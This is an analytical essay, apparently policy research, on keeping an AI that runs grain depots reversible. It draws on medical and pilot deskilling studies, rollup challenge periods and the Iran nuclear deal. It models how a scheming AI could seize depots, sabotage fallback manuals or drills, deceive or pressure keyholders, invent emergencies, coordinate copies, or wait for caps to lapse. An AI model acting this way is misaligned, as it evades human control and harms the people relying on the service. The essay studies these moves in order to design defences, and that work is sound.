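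This is a large drop for such experienced doctors, and not everyone believes the AI caused it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the clinics went from 795 colonoscopies to 1,382 over the same period, counting those done with AI, so tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. He also doubted that a doctor with 27 years of practice could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors had changed their habits instead. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, which found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill after using AI, adds that seasonal variation or a different mix of patients could explain the result. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but no adjustment could separate the AI's effect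 from everything else that changed that winter. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination did not change.

A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI in colonoscopy. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. The six experienced doctors did so in 28.3% of examinations before the AI and 27.2% after its removal. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, and were at 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, that was no different from their starting rate. The trial could have missed a modest decline, partly because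 some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues offer an explanation that would reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Perhaps the loss is temporary and disappears once people have worked unaided for a while. That would be reassuring for medicine, but less so for a fallback, because managers who take over a depot in an emergency do so straight after a long spell of leaving the work to the AI, when they would be at their worst. Some evidence points the other way. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who learned with AI did better later, though their study covers only six doctors.

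The doctors in these studies still did the examination themselves. Airline pilots are closer to depot managers, because automation has taken over whole tasks that they now only supervise. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and took away the automation a piece at a time. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, although only two said they ever practised with all the aids switched off. They did much worse at navigating without the flight computer, a skill all 16 had learned but none still practised. Only one completed the arrival, approach and aborted landing without a significant error, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude on the chart.

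Casner and colleagues cite research from 1971 that found the same split. Pilots who trained to proficiency and then did not fly for four months kept their hand-eye skills but lost much of their ability to recall procedures and keep track of where they were. American rules reflect the difference. A pilot can go almost two years without flying before losing the right to fly in clear weather without passengers, but only six months before losing the right to fly on instruments. The hand-eye finding is disputed. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a manual approach and concluded that automation does erode fine motor skill. Casner and colleagues also had no comparison group of pilots who fly without automation, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost.

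If depot managers are like pilots, they will still know how to drive a forklift and count sacks after a few years, but they will have more trouble deciding which town will run short first and noticing when a delivery that looks normal isn't. Supervising the AI may not keep them in practice. The pilots who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors, and such thoughts were four times as common when the flight computer was doing the work. Casner told Inside Science that "the more capable the automation gets, the worse the problem gets", because the pilot ends up further away from the task.

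None of these studies measured how long a team takes to resume a whole service, so any figure for the depots is a guess. If recovery time grows by three days a month without drills, the five days of tolerable detection time that the new crews added are gone after about 50 days. If each drill brings recovery time back to 15 days, monthly drills keep it at 18 days or less and leave a margin of at least two days. Drills every three months leave no margin for the last 40 days of each quarter, which is when a patient violator would start.

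A drill may not restore that much. Casner and colleagues also gave the pilots faulty instruments, after disabling the system that normally warns of a fault. The seven pilots who said they practised such problems in their airline's regular training did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that the airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, so pilots learn to handle those but not unfamiliar ones. Depot drills would need to vary as real failures do. One month the inspectors might remove the supplier list, and another month give the managers an incorrect stock record.

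### A fallback that the AI has a hand in

A fallback should count only if it works when the AI withholds everything it supplies, including information. The AI knows the depots best, so the cheapest way to prepare a fallback would be to have it write the manual, print the supplier list, train the managers and report how the drills went. But an AI that planned to violate the agreement could leave out a supplier, teach a procedure that fails under load or let the managers win a drill that they would lose in a real conflict. Even an AI with no such intention would write a manual for the depots as it runs them, which may not suit people who can't do what it does.

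The pilots' faulty instruments show how this can go wrong. When one altimeter lagged, others in the cockpit still read correctly. Five of the 16 pilots did not look at them, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude, as did seven of the 11 who looked. In another test, the researchers blocked the system that feeds every airspeed indicator. All but one pilot checked the other instruments, but none showed the right speed, so all but one pilot triggered the stall warning. Managers who compare the AI's stock records with a printout made from those records would have the same problem, which is why the table includes a hand count.

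Ireland's recovery also depended on its attackers. Less than a week after the attack, the criminals released the key that unlocked the files, and PwC judged that recovery would very likely have taken considerably longer without it. The 130-day recovery therefore took place under easier conditions than a violator would allow.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, sets six conditions for any institution in which an AI has authority, and failing any one of them is enough to reject a proposal. One of them, institutional resilience, requires a proposal to show that its failures stay bounded and that the rest of the system can function if the AI institution fails or people have to switch it off. A legal right to override the AI does not meet this condition if nobody has the practical capacity to use it, and using it must not require abilities that the overriding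 body lacks.

Rost then applies the six conditions to a hypothetical superintelligence with limited, constitutionally defined powers. Legitimacy, accountability and freedom from domination all fail because each depends on people being able to judge the AI's conduct for themselves. Resilience fails instead because a single AI is a single point of failure, which Rost thinks better design could fix. This difference is a reason to favour fallbacks, since people can test those on themselves.

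### What an exit option does to the AI's choices

A fallback may also make a violation less attractive. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants something people produce, such as zinc. It is too strong for any government to punish, so people can respond only by moving part of their production to the territory of a rival superintelligence that takes less.

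In each period the AI can take everything, or it can skim, which means taking little enough that people stay. If it takes everything, people leave for good. Let g be what the AI gets in the period when it takes everything, k what it gets from skimming, l what it gets in each period after people have left, and δ the discount factor for next period's payoffs, as in Coe and Vaynman's model. Skimming for ever is worth k/(1 − δ). Taking everything is worth g + δl/(1 − δ). Skimming is at least as good if

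δ(g − l) ≥ g − k

The left side is the AI's discounted loss when people leave, and the right side is its extra gain today from taking everything. With invented values of g = 10, k = 4 and l = 1, the AI will skim if δ is at least 0.67. If l were 3, people leaving would hurt the AI less, so it would have to be more patient to skim, with δ at least 0.86.

Thompson derives the same inequality for an AI with no rivals. If the AI takes everything, people have no reason to produce much afterwards, and the AI loses future income. On this account, the worst outcome can happen only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. Thompson expects a digital mind with no natural lifespan to be patient.

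In the model, people leave for a competing AI, whereas a fallback lets them do without one. The logic carries over if life without the AI is better than staying with an AI that takes everything, which is a low bar. The model also assumes that people are gone by the next period. If leaving takes m days, and the AI can go on taking everything until then, the condition becomes

δ^m (g − l) ≥ g − k

where δ is now a daily discount factor. In the depot example, m is 88 days. With the invented payoffs, the AI will then refrain only if a gain keeps at least half its value when it arrives 150 days late. Cutting recovery to 15 days shortens the 88 days to 43 and the 150 to about 74. An AI that thinks in decades would pass either test, so a faster exit mainly matters for an AI that expects to lose its chance soon, for instance because a successor is about to replace it.

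The exit option protects people less than it first appears to. In the model, the AI never trades honestly once nobody can punish it, and the exit option only makes it steal less. A patient AI could also keep the terms for years, then break them once the managers have retired and people no longer have an exit. Thompson treats the exit option as given, but it lasts only if people maintain it.

### Whether a fallback looks like a plan to cheat

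An AI that sees a government train crews, stockpile locks and rehearse taking depots back might reasonably conclude that the government plans to break the agreement. Nuclear strategists debated a similar problem with disarmament. In *The Abolition* (1984), Jonathan Schell proposed that countries scrap their nuclear weapons but keep the ability to rebuild them. He called this weaponless deterrence, because a country that secretly built bombs would gain little if its rivals could soon build their own. In *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009), the economist Thomas Schelling worried that in a crisis, governments with plans to rearm at short notice would each fear that the other had already begun and be tempted to strike before it finished.

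The analogy fits in one respect. If the AI believed that the government had started to take the depots back, it might hurry to reach the point of no return first. Whether hurrying would help depends on how long each side needs. The AI needs 30 days. If the government needs 60 days to recover, the AI can wait for the first crews to arrive and still finish easily in time. If the government needs 15, the AI loses even if it starts at once. Schelling's danger is greatest when recovery takes about 30 days, because each side might then win by moving first. A government that builds its fallback after handing over the depots passes through that range as its recovery time falls from 60 days to 15, so it should build the fallback before handing them over.

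Schell's analogy is imperfect because a rebuilt bomb can destroy the other side, whereas a crew that can run a depot can only take back what the government handed over. In Iklé's terms, taking it back is a restorative measure. An AI still has a fair complaint, because a government with a good fallback can more easily dismiss it without paying once the work is done. Money in escrow, as in the Redwood Research proposal, would answer part of that complaint, since the government could not recover the money by taking back the depots.

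Writing the fallback into the agreement would also help, because an AI that discovered a secret one would have much more reason to be suspicious. The terms could state how many crews the government will keep and how many drills it will hold each year, without saying when or where. The INF Treaty similarly allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, so an inspection was not in itself a hostile act. The names of the crews and the location of the spare stocks would still have to stay secret, because of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security.

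### Losing the ability with no violation

People could also lose the ability to run the depots even if the AI keeps every term of the agreement. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, voters and audiences. As AI takes over those roles, the pressure to serve people weakens. A state that earns its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens who no longer pay much tax. Losing influence in one area makes it harder to resist losing it in another, and this can happen without any AI scheming or rebelling.

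The depots would start to lose the ability to run without the AI when a manager retired and the ministry did not replace her, because the AI did her job better. After ten years of such decisions, each sensible when made, recovery would take a year. Inspectors would have no violation to report. Rost describes the same drift in governments, where a legislature that sees an AI perform well keeps delegating more to it. Each step is democratic, but together they leave the elected bodies with little to decide.

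Drills can catch this because they measure what people can do, not what the AI has done. The agreement could require the AI to hand depots back if recovery time in the drills exceeds an agreed limit, until the margin returns. At two depots a day, each extra day of recovery would mean two fewer depots for the AI. This would not be a punishment, since the AI would have done nothing wrong. It could avoid the loss by helping the managers stay in practice, provided that someone else judged the result.

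But the objection keeps much of its force, for two reasons. First, the pressures that stop the ministry from replacing a manager also act on the budget for drills, and a finance minister who sees crews practise every year for an emergency that never comes will want to cut the drills. Second, drills protect only the depots. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people could keep every practical skill and still lose the influence they need to make their government take the depots back. Rost draws a lesson from the financial reforms after 2008, when the interests that had made the system fragile also limited how far governments could repair it. By the same reasoning, the rule that ties the number of depots to the drills should be in the agreement from the start, before ministers and suppliers come to depend on the AI.

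## Limiting what one violation can gain

Caps lengthen the time a violator needs to reach the point of no return, while a fallback shortens the time people need to recover. An agreement can limit how much the AI holds when a violation begins (H), how fast it can take more (r), or how soon a large action takes effect. Delaying large actions adds a fixed wait before the AI gains anything, during which people can cancel them.

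### Making large actions wait

Optimistic rollups, payment networks built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, depend on such a wait. Thousands of computers jointly keep Ethereum's public ledger, which makes it hard to cheat but slow and expensive to use. A rollup processes transactions on its own computers, then posts the data to Ethereum with a short claim about the result, such as each user's new balance. Ethereum accepts the claim without checking it unless someone objects within a challenge period, about seven days on the largest rollups. A challenger has to show that one step of the calculation was wrong, and Ethereum recomputes only that step. If the claim was false, Ethereum rejects it and whoever made it loses a deposit.

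A dishonest operator could claim that all the users' money was his, but he would have to wait a week to withdraw it. During that week, anyone with a copy of the data could rerun the calculation, and one honest checker would be enough to stop him. The checker's software needs far less than a week to find the error, and the rest of the time is a margin in case an attacker tries to keep the checker's challenge off the ledger.

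Honest users also have to wait a week to move money from the rollup back to Ethereum. Those in a hurry can sell their claim to a trader, who checks the data, pays them at once and keeps a fee. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a week's delay costs about 0.1% of the sum. Payments inside the rollup take seconds, because the delay applies only to withdrawals, which nobody could reverse afterwards.

The wait protects people only if they can object during it. Until June 2024, OP Mainnet, one of the largest rollups, made its users wait seven days but gave outsiders no working way to challenge a claim, so users had to trust its operators.

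Suppose that in the depot example, where all the numbers are invented, each transfer of a depot to the AI takes effect seven days after the AI requests it. The time to no return rises from 30 days to 37. When ministers decide to act on day 28, the AI has 82 depots instead of 96, and they can cancel the 14 pending transfers without sending out a crew. A mistaken objection would delay the AI by only a few days, so the government could let a junior official object without waiting for ministers to decide.

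Seven days is less than the 18 that inspectors take on average to notice an improper request, though. If their chance of noticing is the same every day, they catch only about a third of these requests within the week. Rollup checkers do better because the operator has to publish everything the checkers need, and the ministry could likewise reject any request with incomplete records. It could also block every transfer until a named person approves it. That is safer when nobody is paying attention, but it takes more staff, and an official who approves fifty requests a week may stop reading them.

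A rollup operator cannot skip the waiting period because Ethereum holds the money, but an AI that can change a depot's locks itself can avoid the wait by not filing a request.

### The caps in the Iranian agreement

The best-documented use of caps to buy time is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), whose negotiators wanted to lengthen Iran's breakout time. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) explains that breakout time depends on a country's enrichment capacity and on the size and enrichment level of its starting stockpile, all of which the agreement capped.

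Enrichment capacity determines how fast a country can enrich uranium. In July 2015 Iran had more than 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and about 10,200 of them were running, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA*. The agreement allowed 5,060 to enrich uranium, all of the oldest model and all at Natanz. Iran had to remove the surplus machines, with their pipes and pumps, and store them under seals that alert the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, if anyone tampers with them. For ten years it could build no more of the old model unless its spares fell below 500. In years 11 to 13 it could introduce better machines only by removing the same capacity in old ones, so it would have to remove seven old centrifuges for each new one that was seven times as efficient.

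The limit on the stock was stricter. Iran had to cut its enriched uranium from about 10,000 kg to 300 kg and keep it there for 15 years (Perkovich, Hibbs and colleagues, 2015, *Parsing the Iran Deal*). It could sell the surplus abroad or dilute it. Powder counted towards the limit as well as gas, because Iran could easily have turned it back into gas. Iran could enrich the uranium to no more than 3.67%, whereas a bomb needs about 90%. With further enrichment, 300 kg would have yielded about a quarter of the material for one bomb, and the old stock enough for roughly eight.

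Together, these limits raised the breakout time from two or three months to about twelve. Cutting the number of centrifuges alone would probably not have been enough. If the earlier estimate counted only running machines, halving them would have doubled the time to four to six months, and the smaller stock would account for the rest.

The agreement also covered plutonium, the other material used to make nuclear bombs. Iran was building a reactor at Arak that could have produced enough for about two bombs a year. Iran had to remove the reactor's core, fill the fuel channels with cement and install a redesigned core that would produce far less plutonium. The Arms Control Association expected that converting the reactor back would take more than 18 months.

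Breakout time leaves out secret plants and the work of building the weapon, and both can matter. The Arms Control Association estimates that before June 2025 Iran could have made enough material for several bombs within a week but would probably have needed up to six months to build the warheads. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors had never visited, so an estimate based on the plants they knew about could not have included it.

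### What happened after 2018

In May 2018 the United States withdrew from the agreement and reimposed its sanctions. A month earlier Mike Pompeo, soon to become Secretary of State, had testified that he had seen no evidence of Iranian noncompliance (Arms Control Association, 2021). Iran kept to the limits for another year, then began to exceed them in stages in retaliation. The table shows how the breakout time changed. The last estimate comes from the US Defense Intelligence Agency, as reported by Legis1.

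| Date | Time to make material for one bomb | Iran's programme |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agreement | 2–3 months | About 10,200 centrifuges running |
| 2016 to early 2019 | About 12 months | Within the caps on uranium |
| December 2020 | 3–4 months | Over several caps since 2019 |
| May 2025 | Under a week | Enriching to 60%; the agreement's monitoring stopped in February 2021 |

The caps delayed Iran even after it stopped observing them. Nineteen months after Iran announced its first breach, its breakout time had fallen by only eight or nine months, because it had to build up its stock of enriched uranium and reinstall centrifuges. Breakout time later collapsed in large part because Iran enriched uranium to a higher level. By June 2025 it had about 440 kg enriched to 60%, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. Per kilogram, that uranium is roughly 20 times as useful for a bomb as the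 uranium Iran could keep under the agreement.

A limit on quantity can leave most of the danger in place if the units differ in value. An AI allowed to run 40 grain depots could choose the port silos that handle most of the grain and leave the village stores to the human managers. A cap on the number of people its depots feed would be harder to get around.

### The response still had to come from governments

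The agreement set out what would happen if another party suspected Iran of cheating. Iran could keep inspectors from a suspicious site for up to 24 days. A commission of the parties had 15 days to settle a complaint, and foreign ministers could take another 15. An advisory board could work alongside the ministers, and the commission then had five days to consider its opinion. A complaining party that was still dissatisfied could go to the UN Security Council. Under a process called snapback, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a single government could bring the sanctions back.

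The stages take 89 days in total. They would have used up the two or three months of breakout time that Iran had in 2015, but they left about nine of the twelve months it had under the agreement. The caps therefore made this procedure possible. A government that needed to act faster could also go straight to the Security Council.

However, renewed sanctions do not remove any centrifuges. Perkovich and colleagues warned in 2015 that governments' willingness to enforce the agreement would depend on the politics of the day, and that trade with Iran would give some governments a reason not to enforce it. Iran had also announced that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop complying.

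The inspectors first verified breaches in July 2019. Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back* reports that France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the snapback on 28 August 2025, and the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that the sanctions returned on schedule on 28 September. The Europeans had taken more than six years to start a 30-day procedure. They had a reason to hesitate, since the United States had abandoned its side of the agreement first. Even so, the delay was far longer than any breakout time the caps could have provided.

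By then Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's enrichment plants in a 12-day campaign in June 2025. American intelligence agencies estimated that Iran was three to six months from a finished weapon before the attack and nine to twelve months from one afterwards, according to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. Under the agreement, Iran would have needed about twelve months just to make the material for a weapon. The bombing delayed Iran, but it also ended inspections at the damaged sites, which made Iran's activities harder to monitor.

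### Where Iran stands in late 2026

Inspectors have still not returned to those sites. In a confidential report of 13 November, the IAEA told member states that it did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency also cannot account for the 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. In September its board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, as Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief said that the agency could not demand access until it condemned the American and Israeli strikes, according to JNS's *Iran*.

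A second war began on 28 February 2026. A draft US-Iran memorandum in June called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). Iran's foreign minister says fighting resumed 15 days after that month's ceasefire agreement. By 21 November, talks had stalled over the stockpile, according to the Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*. Washington wants written guarantees that Iran will eliminate the stockpile, and Iran refuses to send it abroad.

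The Arms Control Association's *Averting a Nuclear Crisis with Iran Post-Snapback* holds that the return of sanctions formally ended the 2015 nuclear agreement. Iran International's *Iran says UN Resolution 2231 has formally ended* (2025) reports Iran's position that the Security Council resolution endorsing the agreement expired on 18 October 2025. Most of the agreement's caps would have expired after 10 to 15 years anyway. A patient violator could wait for such a date, and an AI with no natural lifespan might find that easy.

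### Caps that bind a violator

A violator has already decided to break the terms, so a cap slows it only if something other than the terms stands in its way. The caps in the Iranian agreement varied widely in strength. The cement at Arak made the old core unusable. The surplus centrifuges were less secure because Iran kept them in storage at Natanz, as Chin and Lincy (2017) note in *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*. The seals could alert inspectors but could not stop anyone from taking the machines. Iran would still have needed time to reinstall them. The Arms Control Association thought that dismantling and storing 13,000 centrifuges might take an hour each. If reinstalling them took as long, 20 teams working 12 hours a day would need about 54 days.

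The limit on heavy water, which reactors like Arak use, was only a number in the text. Iran exceeded the 130-ton cap twice. In 2016 it argued that the figure was a guideline, and the commission had to rule that it was binding. Inspectors quickly noticed the excess, but nothing had prevented it.

Suppose the agreement limits the AI to one depot a day. A violator ignores the limit, still takes two a day, and reaches the point of no return in 30 days. An AI that keeps the agreement will obey the limit, but it was not going to seize depots anyway. Suppose instead that each depot has a mechanical lock that only a ministry keyholder can open, and there are only enough keyholders to open one depot a day. The violator's gain then falls to one depot a day, and the time to the point of no return doubles to 60 days.

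If recovery takes 60 days, that raises the tolerable detection time from −40 days to −10, so the agreement still fails. With the trained crews that cut recovery to 15 days, the tolerable detection time would be 35 days, enough for inspectors who notice a violation after 18 days. If 18 days is only their average, they would still be too late about 14% of the time.

A government can tell the two kinds of cap apart by asking what would stop the AI if it decided to ignore the cap.

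| Cap on taking depots | What stops an AI that ignores it | Time to no return |
|---|---|---|
| A clause that allows one a day | Nothing | 30 days |
| A limit of one a day in scheduling software that the AI runs | Nothing that the AI can't change | 30 days |
| Locks that only keyholders can open, at one a day | The keyholders, if the AI cannot deceive, bribe or threaten them | 60 days |
| Only enough lorries to supply one more depot a day | The time it takes to get more lorries | 60 days or fewer |

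The clause is still worth having. With a number in the agreement, nobody has to argue about whether two depots a day is too many, so ministers may decide sooner, although the clause doesn't give them more time to decide.

The keyholders are the weak point of the third cap. An AI that writes most of the ministry's messages could send a keyholder a convincing order to open a depot. To guard against this, the ministry could require two people from different offices to each confirm the order by calling someone they know. The keys also slow down an honest AI. After a flood, the government might want it to take over five depots in a day, so somebody will ask for an emergency exception. If the AI can declare an emergency itself, or cause one by letting a town run short, it can use the exception to remove the cap when it wants to violate the agreement.

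### Adding up small gains

Capping what each copy of an AI can take does little to limit the total, because a developer can run many copies at once, and the AI might do so too. In the example, the AI is 60 depots short of the point of no return. If 60 copies each take one depot on the same day, they reach that point, even though each theft is small.

If each of n copies can take c depots a day, they reach the point of no return in (N − H)/(nc) days. With a limit of one depot a day per copy, a single copy would need 60 days, but 60 copies would need only one day. To keep the time at 30 days with 60 copies, each copy could take only one depot every 30 days, and doubling the number of copies would then halve the time. Since copies are easy to make, the cap has to apply to the total number of depots they take.

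The Iranian agreement set its limits for the whole country. It capped the total number of centrifuges, whichever organisation ran them, and counted uranium in every form. Iran had to remove seven old machines for each new one that was seven times as efficient, which kept total capacity constant. However, inspectors could count only what they knew about, so the total would have left out a secret plant.

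An AI can also spread its gains across different kinds of assets. If it holds 40 depots and all the lorries that serve another 30, a count of depots alone would give 40, though the government may already have lost control of 70.

Small gains can add up over time. If an agreement lets an AI with 40 depots add one a day, with no limit on the total, the AI will have 100 after 60 days without committing a violation. The agreement therefore needs to cap the total as well as the rate. Handing over authority in stages, covered next, allows the cap on the total to start low and rise later.

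Many small thefts give inspectors more chances to notice. If each of the 60 has an independent 5% chance of being caught, the probability that none is caught is 0.95^60, or about 5%. But copies of one AI would probably all use the same trick, so if it fooled one inspector it might fool most of them. An inspector who catches a theft sees the loss at only one depot. Someone has to collect all the reports and look for a pattern, and that person should get them directly from the inspectors, because the AI keeps the stock records.

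### Why a slower start adds so little time

Caps also fail if the AI can speed up. Halving a constant gain rate doubles the time to the point of no return, but if the AI doubles its rate every ten days, halving its starting rate extends that time only from about 16 days to 24. An AI that starts at one depot a day instead of two reaches two a day after ten days. From then on it can grow as it would have without the cap, and it has already gained 14 depots, so the cap delays it by less than ten days.

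The growth formula gives the same result for any numbers. The time to no return at starting rate r is

T(r) = (1/g) ln(1 + x), where x = g(N − H)/r

Here g is ln 2 divided by the doubling time. Halving r doubles x, so

T(r/2) = (1/g) ln(1 + 2x)

Since 1 + 2x is less than 2(1 + x), and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms,

T(r/2) < (1/g)[ln 2 + ln(1 + x)] = (ln 2)/g + T(r)

The term (ln 2)/g is the doubling time, so halving the starting rate always adds less than one doubling time, however large N is. In the example, x is 2.08, T(2) is 16.2 days and T(1) is 23.7 days, so halving the rate adds 7.4 days out of a possible ten.

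Each further halving also adds less than ten days, as the table shows for the invented depots.

| Starting rate | Time to no return at a constant rate | Time if the rate doubles every ten days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 a day | 30 days | 16 days |
| 1 a day | 60 days | 24 days |
| 0.5 a day | 120 days | 32 days |
| 0.25 a day | 240 days | 41 days |

A seven-day wait on every transfer would add seven days no matter how quickly the AI grows, almost as many as halving its starting rate would add. It might add more, because the AI could not use a depot to speed up until the wait was over.

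To get the full 60 days, the government needs a ceiling that holds the rate at one depot a day throughout the violation. A higher ceiling may add little time. Suppose the AI starts at two depots a day and can double its rate to four but go no higher. It gains about 29 depots in the first ten days and the remaining 31 in less than eight more, so it reaches the point of no return on day 18, two days later than with no ceiling.

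A physical cap is a firm limit only if the AI can't use its gains to raise it. A shortage of lorries is a weak cap because each depot the AI takes may come with lorries. A fixed number of keyholders is a stronger one, as long as the AI has no say in hiring them. The Iranian agreement set a firm limit by forbidding Iran to add capacity and by monitoring the workshops that made centrifuge parts. The equivalent for the depots would be to give the AI no control over making new locks and keys or hiring keyholders.

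## Handing over authority in stages

A staged handover starts with a low cap on how many depots the AI holds and raises the cap one step at a time. If the first stage gives the AI 10 depots instead of 40, and the other invented numbers stay the same, the AI needs (100 − 10)/2 = 45 days, instead of 30, to reach the point of no return. If recovery takes 60 days, the agreement still fails, by 25 days instead of 40. If the government has first trained the crews that cut recovery to 15 days, the inspectors can take up to 45 − 10 − 15 = 20 days to detect a violation, two more than they need.

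Starting the AI with fewer depots also leaves fewer to take back. If ministers decide to act on day 28, an AI that began with 10 depots has 66 instead of 96. Eight crews, each taking five days per depot, would recover them in 45 days instead of 60.

### What a stage specifies

The agreement has to settle five things for each stage. The table fills them in for the first stage of the depot example.

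| Part of the stage | First stage |
|---|---|
| What the AI gets | Ten named village depots, with the ordering and the lorries for those ten only |
| How long it lasts | One year |
| What people check | Hand counts against the AI's records, and timed drills at depots that inspectors pick |
| What allows the next stage | People can notice, decide and recover in under 40 days, and the counts match |
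| How people undo it | The ten managers stay on the payroll and keep the keys and supplier accounts |

The 40 days come from the formula. Every ten depots the government adds take five days off the time to no return, so people would have to notice, decide and recover in under 40 days once the AI has 20 depots, in under 35 once it has 30, and in under 30 once it has 40. With the trained crews they need 18 + 10 + 15 = 43 days. Turned round, the condition gives the largest holding that people could still reverse:

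H < N − r(D + C + F)

With these numbers that is 100 − 2 × 43, so the AI can have at most 13 depots. To hand over 40, the government would need inspectors who notice within four days, or a way to slow the AI down. The locks that hold it to one new depot a day would raise the limit to 56 depots.

The test for the next stage is mostly about people because an AI's good conduct with ten depots is weak evidence of how it would behave with forty. An AI waiting for a better chance to violate the agreement would also behave well. A test is also better than a fixed date like those in the Iranian agreement, which would have arrived whether or not anyone trusted Iran by then.

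A stage has to last long enough for inspectors to find violations. If they take 18 days on average to find one, they need 54 days to catch 95% of them. If a violation starts two weeks before the stage ends, they have only a 54% chance of finding it by the end. The government should therefore keep checking for a couple of months after the year is over before it hands over more authority.

If the government keeps the most recent batch of managers until the next stage has passed its own checks, people can always take back at least the last step without the AI's help. Without this rule from the last row of the table, the government could cancel a stage on paper but would have nobody to send in to run it.

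### How large a step can be

The formula limits a step to what people could reverse in time. The step must also be small enough that what the AI could gain by breaking the terms now is worth less to it than what it expects from continuing. Coe and Vaynman's inequality expresses this condition for a deal that stays the same from one period to the next. In a staged handover, the AI's expectations also include the larger stages to come.

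Suppose that each depot the AI runs under the agreement is worth 1 unit a year to it, and that it values a payoff next year at 0.9 of the same payoff now. Running one depot forever is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 units. The government plans to hand over 10 depots in the first year, 20 in the second, 30 in the third and 40 from then on. A successful violation gives the AI 100 depots forever, worth 1,000 units, and a failed one leaves it with nothing. A violation succeeds if inspectors notice it too late, which again has probability exp(−L/18), where L is the tolerable detection time in days. Recovery takes 15 days.

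| Depots | Tolerable detection time | Chance that a violation succeeds | Value of violating now | Value of keeping the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 days | 33% | 329 | 344 |
| 20 | 15 days | 43% | 435 | 371 |
| 30 | 10 days | 57% | 574 | 390 |
| 40 | 5 days | 76% | 757 | 400 |

The first step passes narrowly, and only because the AI expects more depots later. Keeping ten depots for ever would be worth just 100. The later steps all fail. On these numbers, an AI that plans ahead would comply for three years and violate in the fourth, because it would then have 40 depots and the best odds.

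Changing the stages can't fix this, so the government has to make violations harder before it takes the next step. With the locks that limit the AI to one new depot a day, the chance that a violation succeeds falls to 3%, 5%, 8% and 14% at the four stages. A violation is then worth between 27 and 143 units to the AI, and it does better by keeping the terms at every stage.

That result assumes that a successful violation is worth 1,000 units to the AI, a figure nobody can measure. If it were worth 3,000, violating with 40 depots would be worth 429 units against 400 for keeping the terms, and the government should stop at 30. At 10,000 units, no final number of depots would satisfy the incentive rule. An AI that wanted control of a country's food for what that control would let it do, rather than for the income, might well value success that highly. The government should therefore apply the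 reversibility condition first and use the incentive rule only to stop earlier.

### Why cooperation grows slowly when nobody can withdraw it

The government in the example can take depots back, at least in the early stages. *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) studies the case where neither side can take anything back. In its model, two players each choose a level of cooperation in every period and can never lower it. Cooperation makes the player who provides it worse off and the other better off, so in a single period each would rather provide none. One of the paper's examples is disarmament, because a country that has destroyed complex weapons may find it hard to rebuild them.

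In most models of repeated cooperation, a player punishes a cheat by withdrawing cooperation, but here a player can only stop increasing it. The players therefore cannot go straight to full cooperation, because neither would have any further increase to withhold, and each would do better by not making its own increase. The same argument rules out a last step of any size, so cooperation has to keep rising forever, by smaller and smaller amounts.

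Formally, write c(t) for the level that both players have reached in period t, π(a, b) for what a player gets when its own level is a and the other's is b, and δ for the discount factor. A path of rising levels holds together if, in every period,

π(c(t−1), c(t)) / (1 − δ) ≤ π(c(t), c(t)) + δπ(c(t+1), c(t+1)) + …

This is the step-size rule again. The left side is what a player gets by skipping its step in period t, after which both players stop for good, and the right side is what it gets by continuing.

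In an example that Lockwood and Thomas work through, a player gets the other's level minus half the square of its own, and δ is 0.8. The best level for both is 1. If they could withdraw cooperation, they could go there at once, because a cheat would gain 1 and then nothing, while two cooperators would get 0.5 in every period, worth 2.5 in all. When they cannot withdraw, the best path they can sustain follows

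c(t+1) = 0.4 + c(t)² / 1.6

The sequence runs 0.40, 0.50, 0.56, 0.59, 0.62, reaches only 0.69 by the tenth period, and never passes 0.8. A first step larger than 0.4 would not work, because the later increases needed to keep both players honest would have to grow without limit.

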